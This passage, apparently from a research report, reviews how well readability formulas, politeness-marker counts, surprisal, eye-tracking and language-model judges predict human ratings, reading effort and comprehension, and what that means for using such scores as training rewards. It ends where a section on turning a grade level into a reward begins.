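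Of the formulas' components, sentence length did worst at distinguishing readers' opinions of these summaries. This matters to developers choosing a reward for a model that will write for the public, because Flesch-Kincaid and ARI give sentence length more weight than the other formulas do. As the arithmetic showed, the easiest way to lower a Flesch-Kincaid grade is to shorten sentences by adding full stops.

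### Why the correlations vary so much

The formulas do much better on some other collections. Belem and colleagues tested them on five collections, including the science summaries, and compared them with simple counts and several kinds of language-model judge. The table gives Kendall coefficients for a few of these measures, with signs adjusted so that positive numbers mean agreement with the labels. The judge in the last column is Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, given no examples.

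| Texts | What the labels record | Flesch-Kincaid | Dale-Chall | Number of words | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 summaries of scientific papers | Complexity the writer intended | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 excerpts from books and Wikipedia | Ease, from people's choices between pairs | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| 897 explanations written by GPT-4 | Elementary, high-school or graduate level | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
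| 117 explanations curated by people | The same three levels | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| 2,295 science lessons and solutions | School grade, 1 to 12 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.60 |

Flesch-Kincaid's coefficient ranges from 0.15 for the summaries to 0.58 for the explanations. Texts with the same label can't be ranked against each other, which lowers the coefficient. If the three levels are equally common, these values mean that the formula correctly orders about 59% of the pairs of summaries from different levels and about 85% of such pairs of explanations.

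This is partly because the labels measure different things. A formula that predicts school grades has an advantage when the label is an educational level, and it did best on two collections with such labels. Readers of a plain-language summary judge instead whether someone outside the field can get the general idea. Cachola and colleagues argue that this mismatch explains some of the poor results, and that the formulas would measure readability badly even if everyone agreed on what it was.

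How well a formula matches people's ratings also depends on who wrote the text. The two sets of explanations answer the same kind of question ("why" questions about the world) and have the same three labels, but Flesch-Kincaid's agreement with the ratings drops from 0.58 on the explanations people curated to 0.37 on GPT-4's. Sentence length drops from 0.40 to 0.21, while word count rises from 0.15 to 0.46 and overtakes every formula. GPT-4's simpler explanations were shorter, and raters treated longer ones as more advanced. A formula checked on human writing may therefore need checking again on the output of the model it is supposed to train, where it may add nothing to a word count.

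Counting difficult words was, on average, the best of the traditional measures in this comparison. It beat Flesch-Kincaid on four of the five collections, all except the human-curated explanations. It needs only a word list, so it takes as little computation as any formula, but the count also rises with the length of the text.

The raters' reasons suggest why none of these counts predicts their ratings well. Three people assigned a level to each of GPT-4's explanations and said why, and Belem and colleagues sorted the reasons for 90 of the explanations. Raters mentioned wording most often, which supports measuring vocabulary. But those who chose high-school or graduate level often referred to where a topic is taught, for example in undergraduate chemistry. Those who chose elementary level often pointed to examples and analogies, of the kind "you'd say to a toddler", but a formula registers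 a well-chosen analogy only as extra words.

### Sorting levels and ranking drafts

The formulas work best for comparing texts written for very different readers. Cachola and colleagues ran Flesch-Kincaid on ten collections of scientific summaries, and the one for children, from *Science Journal for Kids*, got the lowest average grade, 8.4. Their best judge also rated it the most readable, at 4.4 out of 5. A formula may be enough for a publisher who wants to know whether a children's magazine is written at roughly the right level.

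Even here, the formula badly misranked the abstracts of computer science papers. It put them second easiest, at grade 11.5, ahead of all six collections intended for the public or for journalists, while the judge put them last, at 1.3. Technical writing is full of abbreviations, which a formula treats as short words. One medical abstract about "GCDC", an acid in the blood, got a grade of 10.0, although it never explains what the acid is beyond giving its full chemical name. A children's summary about generating electricity from artificial leaves got 16.5, probably because of words like "electricity" and "harvesting". The judge gave the abstract 1 and the children's summary 4.

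A reward has a harder job than sorting magazines, since GRPO compares drafts of the same answer. Suppose a score has a correlation of r with difficulty across a wide collection. Now take a narrower set of texts, whose true difficulty varies only k times as much, and assume that the score's errors stay the same size. The correlation in the narrower set is

r × k ÷ √(1 − r² + r² × k²)

Flesch's original correlation with the children's reading lessons was 0.70. If four drafts of a mortgage letter differ from each other a quarter as much as those lessons did, then k is 0.25 and the correlation falls to 0.24. With bell-shaped distributions, the share of pairs in the right order falls from 75% to 58%. The assumption about errors is probably too pessimistic in one respect. All the drafts are about mortgages, so an error caused by the vocabulary of mortgages affects them equally and cancels out.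 Studies that compare versions of the same text suggest that this doesn't help much.

Liu, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Under Imperfect Benchmarks and Ratings*, had four sizes of Llama 3 model, from one billion to 70 billion parameters, simplify the same 260 difficult sentences. Three specialists in language processing rated 80 of the 1,040 simplifications (20 sentences, four versions each) on a five-point scale. They clearly preferred the larger models' work, with a Spearman rank correlation of 0.76 between rating and model size. But on average, larger models lowered the Flesch-Kincaid grade by less, so their simplifications scored worse on that formula.

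An example that Liu and colleagues print shows how this can happen. The original sentence explains that chemical plants with advanced payment systems need strong cybersecurity to protect their data. In the smallest model's version, using the payment systems "helps keep the important things safe", which gets the point backwards, and a second sentence adds that strong security measures are needed. The largest model's version explains, in one long sentence of mostly one-syllable words, that a plant with new ways to pay needs strong protection for its computers and money information "so it doesn't get stolen or hurt". The scores come out like this:

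| Version | Words per sentence | Syllables per word | Flesch-Kincaid grade | Reading Ease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest model | 11 | 1.68 | 8.5 | 53.4 |
| Largest model | 34 | 1.35 | 13.6 | 57.9 |

Flesch-Kincaid rates the muddled version five grades easier than the accurate one. Reading Ease uses the same counts but rates the accurate one as easier. Training would therefore push the model in opposite directions depending on which formula the developer had picked.

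The raters in this study judged the overall quality of each simplification, not just how easy it was to read, so some of the disagreement comes from qualities that readability formulas aren't designed to measure. The raters were also specialists, while the intended readers of simplified text usually aren't. The study compared the formula's scores with model size over the whole set, so it doesn't include a direct correlation between those scores and the ratings.

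*Readability Measures and Automatic Text Simplification* (Cardon and Doğruöz, 2025) comes closer to a direct test. It compares eight readability formulas and 1,066 other features of vocabulary, grammar and cohesion with people's ratings of 600 simplifications of 100 sentences. Fifteen crowdworkers had rated each simplification from 0 to 100 for simplicity, fluency and how well it kept the original meaning.

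The best of more than a thousand measures had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's simplicity ratings. None of the eight formulas made the top ten, so each had a correlation below 0.16. Choosing the best of so many measures also overstates its correlation, because with 600 texts one of them would probably reach about 0.13 by chance. Results were similar on 500 simplified paragraphs, each rated by three people.

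Some of the features that did correlate with simplicity would be risky to reward. Raters found sentences slightly simpler when the simplification removed conjunctions and other connecting words, but cutting such a word made the school text about trees harder to follow. Ratings of meaning were easier to predict than ratings of simplicity. The more words a simplification cut, the worse raters thought it kept the meaning, with a correlation of about 0.39. A reward for brevity would therefore work against preserving meaning.

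The test material partly explains these weak results. Liu and colleagues point out that the 600 simplifications include the output of old systems that made errors a modern model rarely would. One system reduced a sentence about a news agency updating its stylebook every year to ", the stylebook is updated". People would rate that poorly, but its Flesch-Kincaid grade is 6.6, against 13.4 for the original. The formulas might match people's ratings better if the set had fewer broken sentences.

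Raters also disagree with each other, and no measure can match ratings that are mostly noise. Liu and colleagues calculated the intraclass correlation for several sets of ratings, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from the texts rather than the raters. For simplicity in one widely used set of news simplifications, it was 0.054. Even a perfect measure of simplicity could correlate with a single such rater at only about 0.23, the square root of 0.054. Averaging over many raters, giving clearer instructions and using better texts all help. The three specialists' ratings reached 0.67. Cardon and Doğruöz's data had 15 raters per sentence, which should have averaged away much of the noise, so noise is unlikely to explain all of the formulas' failure on that data.

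The evidence is mixed. Cardon and Doğruöz cite a 2024 study by Engelmann and colleagues that ranked texts by comparing them in pairs. Dale-Chall, which uses a list of familiar words, matched human judgements better than any other method, including GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. Flesch Reading Ease did worst. Dale-Chall also did better than the other formulas on the summaries that Cachola and colleagues used, but it was well behind Flesch-Kincaid on the school science texts.

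Language-model judges are an alternative to the formulas, and a later section covers their use as rewards. They match people's ratings better than the formulas do in nearly every comparison here, but they have biases of their own. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) scored abstracts from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, from 1987 to 2024. Every traditional formula showed the abstracts getting harder to read. Scores from six language-model judges showed no real change until 2022 and then improved markedly, just as writing assistants based on language models became available. The paper suggests that the judges may give high scores for the fluency of machine-assisted prose without accounting for the effort of reading long, dense sentences. It has no human ratings of abstracts across those decades, so the abstracts may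 really have improved. Still, a judge that favors the style of language models could mislead someone who is training one.

### Polite words and what people make of them

The phrases on a typical list of politeness markers vary a good deal in reliability. In *T-FIX*, Havaldar, You and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models explain their answers with the kind of reasons experts would use. In one task, a model rated the politeness of a snippet of conversation from 1 to 5 and gave its reasons. A second model then judged how well each reason matched a list of politeness cues that psychologists had approved, and the psychologists checked the second model's decisions on 10 to 20 examples.

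The reviewers agreed with the language model about "thank you" and "please". They thought it gave too much credit to "I think", "maybe" and "could you", which didn't always make a remark more polite. It also gave full credit to "we" as a sign of solidarity in a case where "we" just meant an institution. The review was very small and covered a language model's decisions, not a phrase counter's. But the same weakness is worse in a phrase counter, since it can't give "maybe" partial credit when the context calls for it. The ratings of Wikipedia and Stack Exchange requests also fit this pattern, since requests with thanks were rated far higher than requests with hedges.

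The models' politeness ratings were inaccurate even without a phrase list. Across six models and four ways of prompting, the mean squared error ranged from 0.67 to 1.06, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.8 to 1.0 points on a five-point scale.

These cues also reflect a particular culture. Under the Iranian customs called taarof, being polite can mean refusing an offer several times, or making one that the other person isn't expected to accept. *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl et al., 2025) gives the example of a taxi driver who tells a passenger at the end of a ride, "Be my guest this time." A passenger who doesn't know the custom might reply, "That's very kind, thank you so much!" An Iranian passenger would insist on paying: "No, I couldn't possibly. Please, let me pay for your service."

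On the two-phrase list used earlier ("thank you" and "please"), the first reply has a politeness density of 29%, because two of its seven words belong to a marker. The second reply's density is 9%, or one word in eleven. The first reply therefore scores about three times as high, even though an Iranian driver would find it rude.

Gohari Sadr and colleagues built a set of 450 role-play scenarios, 70% of which call for taarof. They wrote 100 themselves, GPT-4 generated variations on those, and native Persian speakers checked them all. The researchers then ran a small Llama 3 model's answers through Polite Guard, a trained politeness classifier from Intel. It labelled 84.5% of the answers "polite" or "somewhat polite", but only 41.7% of them did what Persian custom expects in the scenarios that call for taarof. GPT-4 judged whether the answers followed the custom by comparing each one with a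 written description of the expected behaviour, and its judgements matched people's on 94% of a sample of 50.

The model handled taarof about as well as people who hadn't grown up with the custom. In scenarios that call for taarof, 11 native Persian speakers met the expectation 81.8% of the time, compared with 60.0% for 11 people from Persian-speaking families abroad and 42.3% for 11 non-Iranians. In scenarios where the custom calls for a direct answer, the non-Iranians did nearly as well as the other two groups. The five language models in the study scored 76% to 93% on those scenarios, but none exceeded 42% where taarof was expected.

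Some models were more capable than their English answers suggested. When the researchers translated the scenarios into Persian, the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 improved from 36.6% to 68.6%. A score based on English politeness markers wouldn't reward that improvement, because most of the errors were polite by English standards, such as accepting an offer without first refusing it or making a request too directly.

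Taarof is an extreme case, but a milder version of the problem exists within one language. If a customer offers to send a bank more documents, the courtesy of the reply "Thank you, please do" depends on whether the bank needs them. Neither a phrase list nor a classifier given only the reply can account for that.

### Which replies people prefer

People don't necessarily prefer the reply with the most politeness markers either. In *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, Zhao and Hawkins (2025) collected feedback on imaginary performances, such as a concert or a presentation. Each scenario specified the speaker's true opinion, from zero to three hearts, and most also specified whether the speaker wanted to be informative, kind or both. People wrote 624 replies, and three language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B), instructed to keep their replies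 short, wrote another 624. Another 156 people then compared pairs of replies.

Raters chose the language model's reply over the person's 66% of the time. That share was highest (72%) when the speaker's goal was to be informative and lowest (about 58%) when the scenario gave no goal.

People and models both used more compliments and friendly interest as the performance got better. But people also dropped the hedging and indirectness when they had something nice to report, while models kept much of it. Zhao and Hawkins worry that people may take hedged praise for disguised criticism. Models were also indirect in a separate multiple-choice test, where they sometimes softened bad news even when the scenario called for accuracy.

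Zhao and Hawkins found no significant difference in the mix of politeness strategies between the replies that people chose and the ones they rejected, so the data don't show that raters like hedging. The words barely differed either. A classifier working from numerical representations of the texts could tell people's replies from models' 83% of the time, but it could identify the preferred replies only 54% of the time. Counting thanks, hedges and compliments therefore wouldn't explain why people chose one reply over another. Zhao and Hawkins don't know the reason, but suggest that some evaluators may have ignored the stated goal and picked whichever reply sounded nicer.

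Requests on Wikipedia range from grateful to hostile, and politeness markers separate the two ends well. But replies from a modern language model are nearly all polite already, so a politeness score could match people's ratings of "please" and "thank you" perfectly and still not help choose between two courteous drafts. Readability formulas have the same difficulty with drafts of one answer.

Criticism made by hinting is also hard to recognize, even for a language-model judge. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used such a judge to sort remarks into Brown and Levinson's four strategies: being blunt, friendly or deferential, or hinting. On remarks from Werewolf, a party game in which players accuse each other of being secret werewolves, the judge matched 91% of the labels on which two researchers had agreed. On 135 replies from the Zhao and Hawkins data,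 it matched 70%. It identified all 31 blunt remarks in those replies but only one of the 14 hints.

The likely reason is that the people who labelled those replies knew what the speaker really thought, while the judge saw only the words. "It was interesting" is an evasion if the speaker privately gave the performance zero hearts, and a mild compliment if not. Li and colleagues therefore treat their own counts of hints as minimums. Fourteen remarks are too few for a precise estimate, but the explanation applies to any score computed from the text alone. For example, "Your application would be stronger with a larger deposit" may be friendly advice or a refusal, and an applicant can't tell which from the wording.

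Li and colleagues also had a language model rewrite 13 remarks from the game in each of the four styles, and two of the researchers checked whether the meaning had survived. Both agreed that it had in 12 of the 13 deferential versions and 11 of the friendly ones, but in only one of the hints. As a hint, for example, a direct accusation became "I'll leave it to everyone else to decide what that pattern usually means". The two researchers often disagreed because one was much stricter, so the exact numbers call for some caution, but this probably doesn't explain the large difference between hints and the other styles.

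## How the scores compare with reading behaviour and comprehension

Finding a text clear, reading it smoothly and understanding it are different things, so ratings of clarity aren't always a good guide to comprehension. A mortgage applicant can read "We can't offer you credit at this time" without a pause, rate it very clear, and have no idea whether to apply again next month. Another applicant can struggle through a dense contract and understand every clause. Researchers measure perceived clarity with ratings, ease of reading with reading times and eye movements, and comprehension with questions or by having people recall what they read.

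Most readability formulas were developed from comprehension tests. Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues (2025, *Surprisal Takes It All*) quote Flesch's 1948 remark that data on how easily adults read and with how much interest would be "far better" than children's test answers. Nobody had collected such data at the time.

The formulas seem to predict reading speed better than understanding. Bruce and colleagues cite a 1976 review by the readability researcher George Klare of 65 studies on how formula scores relate to readers' performance. The relation was positive in 39 of them, but in only half of the studies that measured comprehension. Klare also noted that journals report positive results more often than negative ones, so the true share of positive results is probably lower.

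American schoolbook publishers were writing to these formulas decades before anyone trained a language model on one.

### Textbooks written to a grade level

By the early 1980s, some US states would consider a textbook series only if it met specified reading levels. In *Readability Formulas May Be Dangerous to Your Textbooks*, Armbruster, Osborn and Davison imagine an author whose biology chapter scores at too high a grade level. The author replaces technical words with easy ones and ends up writing that a cell "is made of living stuff". Splitting sentences causes more trouble. The author's explanation of why stomates, the pores in a leaf, close at night becomes five short sentences, starting with "The light fades in the evening. Photosynthesis becomes slower."

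These statements have a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 5.5, which is low enough for a sixth-grade book. A fuller version links the steps with "because", "causes" and "consequently", and adds that carbon dioxide builds up in the dark because the leaf keeps producing it. Its grade is 8.2, which is too high for the same book.

Deleting a single "because" can have the same effect. Anderson and Davison give an example about a light switch:

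| Version | Flesch-Kincaid grade |
|---|---|
| The lights went off because I moved the switch. | 1.0 |
| I moved the switch. The lights went off. | −2.2 |

The second version is more than three grades easier, but it doesn't make clear whether the switch put the lights out or the writer moved it to turn them back on. Similarly, a bank's letter that reads "We cancelled your card. You missed a payment." might mean that the bank cancelled the card because of the missed payment, or that the payment failed because the card no longer worked.

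Several experiments show that connecting words like "because" can help readers understand a text. Anderson and Davison describe work by David Pearson in the 1970s, which found that children preferred sentences joined by such a word to a series of short ones, and understood them better. Judith Irwin found in 1980 that fifth-graders and college students also understood longer texts better with the connecting word, when cause and effect could plausibly run either way. A follow-up in 1984 found the same for fifth- and eighth-graders, regardless of how well they read. Younger children, however, had trouble when the "because" clause came first.

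Publishers' adaptations often removed such words. A 1980 study by Alice Davison and colleagues examined reading materials that editors had adapted to fit the formulas, including the school text about trees that lost its "by" when an editor split a sentence. According to Bruce and colleagues, the study found that the changes didn't help and in many cases made the texts harder.

Short sentences may still help weaker readers. Anderson and Davison report preliminary results from another of Davison's studies, in which seventh-graders generally understood texts with long sentences as well as texts with short ones, except for the weakest third of readers. This matters for public information because many of the people who read it are also weak readers.

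The reading levels were also unreliable. Armbruster and colleagues ran four formulas on one passage from a sixth-grade science book and got grades from 3.1 to 7. With a single formula, four passages from a fifth-grade social studies book ranged from fourth to eleventh grade. A publisher who needed a lower number could therefore get one by choosing another formula or other passages, without changing the book.

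Anderson and Davison argue that writing schoolbooks to fit the formulas also distorted the research. Publishers gave younger children ever shorter words and sentences. Researchers then studied those schoolbooks and found that short words and sentences went with easy reading. Each round made the formulas look more accurate. Anderson and Davison suspect that unfamiliar subjects, rather than long words, cause most of the difficulty, and that the two are more closely linked in schoolbooks than they need to be. They write that most third-graders could follow a story about a girl and her puppy in fancy language, but few could grasp an economics treatise, however simple its wording.

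### Experiments with revised texts

Examples from textbooks don't show how rewriting for readability works on average, because critics can always find a bad edit. *The Role of Word Difficulty and Sentence Length in Text Comprehension* (Duffy and U'Ren, 1982) reports five experiments that tested this with US Navy recruits, most of them 17 to 20 years old.

They took eight passages from a standard reading test and made three new versions of each. For the first, they replaced uncommon words with words from lists of familiar ones, which changed 13% of all the words. For the second, they rewrote every sentence as a simple one with no more than two phrases, adding connecting words where the story needed them. The third version combined both changes. This was careful editing of the kind that writing guides recommend, and it had a large effect on the scores:

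| Version | Words per sentence | Flesch-Kincaid grade |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.3 | 11.5 |
| Easier words | 22.0 | 10.1 |
| Shorter sentences | 9.8 | 7.3 |
| Both | 10.2 | 5.5 |

In the first experiment, 230 recruits looked at the questions, read a passage at an unhurried pace and then answered. They got 60.0% right with the original vocabulary and 63.3% with the easier words. Shorter sentences did not significantly improve comprehension. Weaker readers did slightly worse with the version that had both changes than with the original, even though the simplified version scored six grades easier on readability.

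Because the recruits may have had enough time to work through the hard versions, Duffy and U'Ren gave 571 other recruits the same material under tight time limits. Easier words raised the weaker readers' scores from 26.0% to 30.7%. The version with only shorter sentences produced the lowest scores, although that difference could be due to chance.

Multiple-choice questions might have hidden a benefit, since people can often guess the answers without reading the passage. In the third experiment, 124 recruits took a cloze test instead, filling in missing words in two passages. Their scores didn't differ significantly across the four versions.

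Across all five experiments, Duffy and U'Ren found only one gain large enough to matter in practice. It came only from easier words, when weaker readers had to answer from memory without knowing the questions in advance. Even the small gains from vocabulary may be overstated, because the versions with easier words also had easier wording in the multiple-choice questions.

The readability scores were therefore a poor guide to which edits would help. Shortening sentences lowered the Flesch-Kincaid grade by 4.2 without measurably improving comprehension, while replacing words lowered it by only 1.4 but produced every clear gain. A model trained to lower the grade would mostly learn to shorten sentences, which had no measurable benefit for these readers.

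Earlier experiments had also found weak evidence or none that simplifying a text improves comprehension. Duffy and U'Ren describe a 1962 study by Edmund Coleman that compared versions of a psychology text whose sentences averaged 38.6 and 15.4 words. The difference in comprehension was only marginally significant. A 1974 study simplified technical material by 3.5 grade levels and found a marginal effect in one of three experiments. Another study, in 1979, found no effect, even when the material was four grades below the participants' reading level.

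Vocabulary doesn't seem to matter much either, at least within ordinary limits. Anderson and Davison summarize four experiments in which Peter Freebody and Anderson replaced between a sixth and a third of the content words in children's texts with harder synonyms, such as "pulverize" for "grind". The substitutions accounted for 4% of the variation in comprehension on average. Prior knowledge can matter far more. In another study they cite, Navy personnel who knew a lot about the Navy could understand Navy texts five grades harder than those who knew little could.

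Rewriting can still improve comprehension. In 1979 Robert and Veda Charrow revised the instructions that judges read to juries. One revision used simpler words and shorter sentences to get a better readability score, but it didn't improve people's recall and sometimes made it worse. The other made the important points stand out by cutting distractions and making the grammar follow the meaning. It improved both recall and paraphrasing, though it barely changed the readability scores. For example, it changed a statement that negligence must "contribute as a proximate cause of the injury" to one that the plaintiff "actually helped cause his own injury". Both full sentences have 17 words and 32 syllables, so they have the same Flesch-Kincaid grade, 13.3.

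A clearer text can get a worse readability score. In 1984, Isabel Beck and colleagues revised two stories for third-graders to clarify pronouns, unfamiliar ideas and the links between events. Both strong and weak readers remembered more of the main points of the revised versions, although the revisions raised the reading level by a grade.

The formulas' defenders could answer that Klare and Jeanne Chall, who helped create the Dale-Chall formula, had both warned for years that the formulas predict the difficulty of finished text and are not a guide to writing it. According to Duffy and U'Ren, Klare thought a formula could help a writer who looked for a good short word, but not one who settled for any short word. He also argued that simplification fails when readers are highly motivated, already know the subject or have plenty of time, and that it has to change both words and sentences a lot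 to work.

Duffy and U'Ren designed their experiments with those conditions in mind. Their recruits didn't know the topics and had little reason to try hard. For the weaker readers in the timed experiment, the full revision lowered the text from about three grades above their reading level to about two below. The revision still didn't help much. Klare's distinction between using a formula to check text and using it to write text holds up better, but it counts against using a formula as a reward.

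### What readers' eyes do

A revision can make a text easier to read without changing people's answers on a comprehension test, if they would have understood the original anyway. Eye tracking can pick up this difference. Hard text generally makes people look longer at words, skip fewer of them and go back to earlier words more often.

Gruteke Klein and colleagues tested 20 ways of scoring readability against eye-movement recordings from 638 adults, 360 of whom were native English speakers. The texts were 30 Guardian articles, totalling 162 paragraphs, which staff at a language-learning website had rewritten in simpler English. Each person read some paragraphs in the original and others in the simplified version, but never both versions of the same paragraph. On average, 106 people read each version of a paragraph.

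The simplified paragraphs were shorter, and their sentences averaged 16.9 words instead of 20.8. In an earlier analysis of the native speakers, simplification reduced the average time spent on a word by 12 milliseconds, and 42% of these readers read significantly faster. The study tested whether readability scores could predict which paragraphs and sentences would benefit most from simplification.

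The researchers calculated how much simplifying each text changed its readability score and three measures of reading: the total time spent on each word that readers looked at, the share of words they skipped, and the number of backward jumps per word. They then correlated the change in score with the change in each measure. Comparing two versions of the same text removes most of the differences in subject matter, as comparing drafts does in training.

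The scores generally correlated weakly with reading behaviour and comprehension, and many of the correlations weren't statistically different from zero. Dale-Chall and Coleman-Liau did best among the traditional formulas, probably because their scores closely follow word length. Lexile and TextEvaluator, two commercial systems that American schools and test makers use, did especially badly. Newer methods weren't consistently better than old ones.

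Six language models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, did no better when the researchers asked them for a text's grade level. Four different prompts gave similar results, so the wording probably isn't the cause. The result is surprising because language-model judges beat the formulas in nearly every comparison with people's ratings. A judge may be able to predict which text people will call clear but not where simplification saves them effort.

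Simple properties of words matched or beat the best of these methods in most comparisons. They included average word length, how common the words are, and surprisal, which was usually the best of all. Surprisal measures how hard a word is to predict from the words before it:

surprisal = −log₂(probability of the word given the preceding words)

Surprisal measures how unlikely a word is, using a probability from a language model. A word with a one-in-two chance has a surprisal of 1 bit. The average was 5.01 bits in the original articles (about a one-in-32 chance) and 4.77 bits in the simplified ones (about one in 27). Surprisal and the other word properties outperformed the standard scores most clearly on backward jumps, where nearly all of those scores failed.

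The formulas looked better when the researchers dropped the pairing and compared scores with reading measures across all the texts. This suggests the formulas respond partly to what a text is about, as Ehara's proof also implies. Surprisal did about equally well with or without the pairing. Its results in the paired comparison were also fairly stable across 32 language models, which ranged from 70 million to 13 billion parameters.

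Noise in the eye-tracking data could lower all these correlations, but it wouldn't explain why word length alone did better than formulas that already include it. The likely reason is that the formulas also include sentence length. Adding sentence length to a useful measure of words seems to make it worse at predicting how smoothly people read, just as it did with ratings of science summaries.

The study covers only adults reading English news that people had simplified by hand. Eye movements also depend on interest and familiarity, which simplification might change. There is also some reason for caution about surprisal. In matched sentences from English Wikipedia and its Simple English edition, the simple versions had slightly higher surprisal, 5.98 bits against 5.91. However, many of those pairs are badly matched, or the simple version is not really simpler, so this result may be due more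 to the collection than to surprisal as a measure.

Gruteke Klein and colleagues recommend surprisal for assessing text, but a model rewarded for low surprisal could earn the reward by repeating itself, because repeated phrases are easy to predict. Training with a KL penalty already includes a mild version of this reward, since the penalty grows when the starting model gives the text a low probability.

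### Steering a model by predicted reading time

Säuberli, Jepifanova and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Reading Ease with Gaze-Guided Text Generation*, used eye movements to guide a model's writing instead of just evaluating it. They steered a small version of Llama 3.2, without retraining it, by adding a second model that predicts how long readers will look at a word before moving on. They had trained this second model on eye-movement recordings from 107 native English speakers.

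As the language model writes, the program takes its eight most likely continuations and gives each one a total score:

total = log probability + weight × predicted reading time

A negative weight favours words that people read quickly. Suppose "perpetually" has a log probability of −1.0 and a predicted reading time of 0.6 on the model's scale, while "always" has −1.5 and 0.2. Without steering, "perpetually" ranks higher. With a weight of −2 on reading time, "perpetually" totals −2.2 and "always" totals −1.9, so "always" ranks higher. The program keeps eight partial texts at a time, so it can drop a word choice that turns out badly a few words later.

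The researchers generated six short stories at each of three weights: −2 for easier text, 0 for no steering, and +2 for harder text. Twelve native and 12 non-native English speakers each read six stories while a camera tracked their eyes. The table gives the estimated average first-pass reading time per word, in milliseconds:

| Readers | Easier | No steering | Harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 79 | 90 | 120 |
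| Non-native speakers | 117 | 130 | 178 |

The steering worked, but it made text harder much more effectively than it made text easier. Native speakers spent about 13% less time per word on the easier stories and 34% more on the harder ones. Säuberli and colleagues point out that there is a limit to how easy a text can be, but not to how hard. Readers also rated the stories at higher weights as more difficult but about equally interesting. Non-native readers found the harder stories less natural.

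Word choice explains nearly all of steering's effect on reading times. Once the researchers accounted for the length of each word and the share of people who know it, steering made no further difference for native speakers. For non-native speakers, the only remaining effect was 8 milliseconds, from the harder setting. The gaze model explained 35.5% of the variation in reading times, only slightly more than the 31.4% explained by a simple calculation from word length and frequency.

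The easier stories tended to have more words in total and longer sentences, but the words were shorter and more familiar. Their Flesch-Kincaid grades still tended to be lower because the words were so much shorter. People therefore spent less time on each word despite the longer sentences, although they didn't necessarily finish sooner. This doesn't show that long sentences are harmless, because the time someone first spends on a word depends mostly on the word itself. Difficulty with a whole sentence is more likely to show up when readers go back over it. Säuberli and colleagues tried a measure that includes going back, but their model predicted it much less well.

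When the steering weight went beyond 3 in either direction, the stories sometimes became repetitive, and at +5 one of them turned into a run-on hyphenated phrase about coming second. The log probability plays much the same role here as the KL penalty does in training, and a large enough steering weight overwhelms it.

The study doesn't show whether people understood the easier stories better. Each story had one question, meant to check attention, and people answered 94.4% of these correctly, which left hardly any room for higher scores on the easier stories.

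### A large trial of simplified text

Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025), all at Google, tested understanding directly in *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*. They recruited 4,563 people through a survey platform and randomly assigned them to original texts, simplified texts or both. The 31 texts covered six subject areas, including medical research, law and personal finance, and the researchers excluded anyone with a background in the subject. After each text, people answered two five-option multiple-choice questions. They also said how confident they were and how easy they had found the task.

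A version of Google's Gemini model wrote the simplified texts. The researchers had improved its instructions over 824 rounds, using two language-model judges. One rated the output's readability. The other listed the original's claims, looked for each in the simplified version, and deducted points for errors, most heavily for false statements. The researchers chose a judge over the Flesch-Kincaid formula partly because changes in the formula's score had only a limited correlation with people's ratings of ease. Unlike a readability formula, their score also fell when the simplified text lost or changed the original's meaning.

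People who could look back at the text answered 44.3% of the questions correctly with the original and 48.2% with the simplified version, a gain of 3.9 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 6.3). When people had to answer from memory, accuracy was up to nine points lower, but simplification still raised it by about four points.

The gain varied widely by subject. It was 14.6 points for medical research, but 5.5 for finance, 3.8 for aerospace and computer science, and 3.5 for law. Simplification helped most with questions that few people could answer from the original, and the medical texts had many of those.

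The trial doesn't compare gains in accuracy with changes in a readability formula across its texts. But Guidroz and colleagues print both versions of the three medical excerpts behind the largest gains, so anyone can work out their scores. In this table, each abbreviation counts as one syllable:

| Excerpt | Number of words | Words per sentence | Flesch-Kincaid grade | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
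| A lung disease | 90 → 115 | 22.5 → 16.4 | 19 → 10 | 38 points |
| Cells of the liver | 93 → 137 | 18.6 → 22.8 | 19 → 13 | 28 points |
| A drug's effect on drinking | 89 → 111 | 29.7 → 27.8 | 18 → 15 | 28 points |

All three grades fell, so the formula matched the direction of the gains. It matched their size less closely, since the liver and drug excerpts gained equally although one grade fell about twice as much as the other. Three excerpts chosen for their large gains can't establish a general relation, but they show what successful simplification can look like. Every text got longer because the model kept many technical terms and explained them. For instance, it described a macrophage as "a cell that eats up harmful things". In the liver excerpt, these explanations made the average sentence four words longer.

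Even the simplified drug excerpt has a college-level grade, and all three rewrites would fail a reward for reaching eighth grade.

Participants in the trial by Guidroz and colleagues came from a paid survey platform and may have hurried, which would explain why fewer than half the answers were correct. People who need the information might benefit more or less from simplification than these participants did. Accuracy was lower on some questions after simplification, and Guidroz and colleagues can't tell whether this was chance or whether the model had distorted the text.

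Readers' own impressions didn't match their understanding very well either. On five-point scales, simplification raised confidence by 0.24 points and ease by 0.33. Confidence rose significantly in biology and in literature and philosophy, but the paper doesn't report better accuracy in either. In aerospace and computer science, accuracy improved without a significant rise in confidence. A developer relying only on these confidence ratings would have misjudged where simplification improved understanding.

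## What happens when a model is trained on a readability score

Unlike the score behind Google's simplified texts, a readability formula does not penalize lost content. A model trained on one can leave out half of what the reader needs and still get a perfect score if the remaining sentences are short and plain. Researchers have trained models this way on news summaries, scientific abstracts, health advice, translations and essays. The scores usually improve, but in several cases the text loses information or gains junk.

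### From a grade to a reward

The simplest reward is the raw score, such as the negative of the grade level. Wang and colleagues first tried this with ARI. Moving a text from grade 6 to grade 4 raises the reward as much as moving it from grade 14 to grade 12, though few adults need the first change. A pass mark, such as the eighth-grade limit in Cheng and colleagues' mortgage-explanation system, avoids this problem but gives slightly hard and very hard drafts the same reward.

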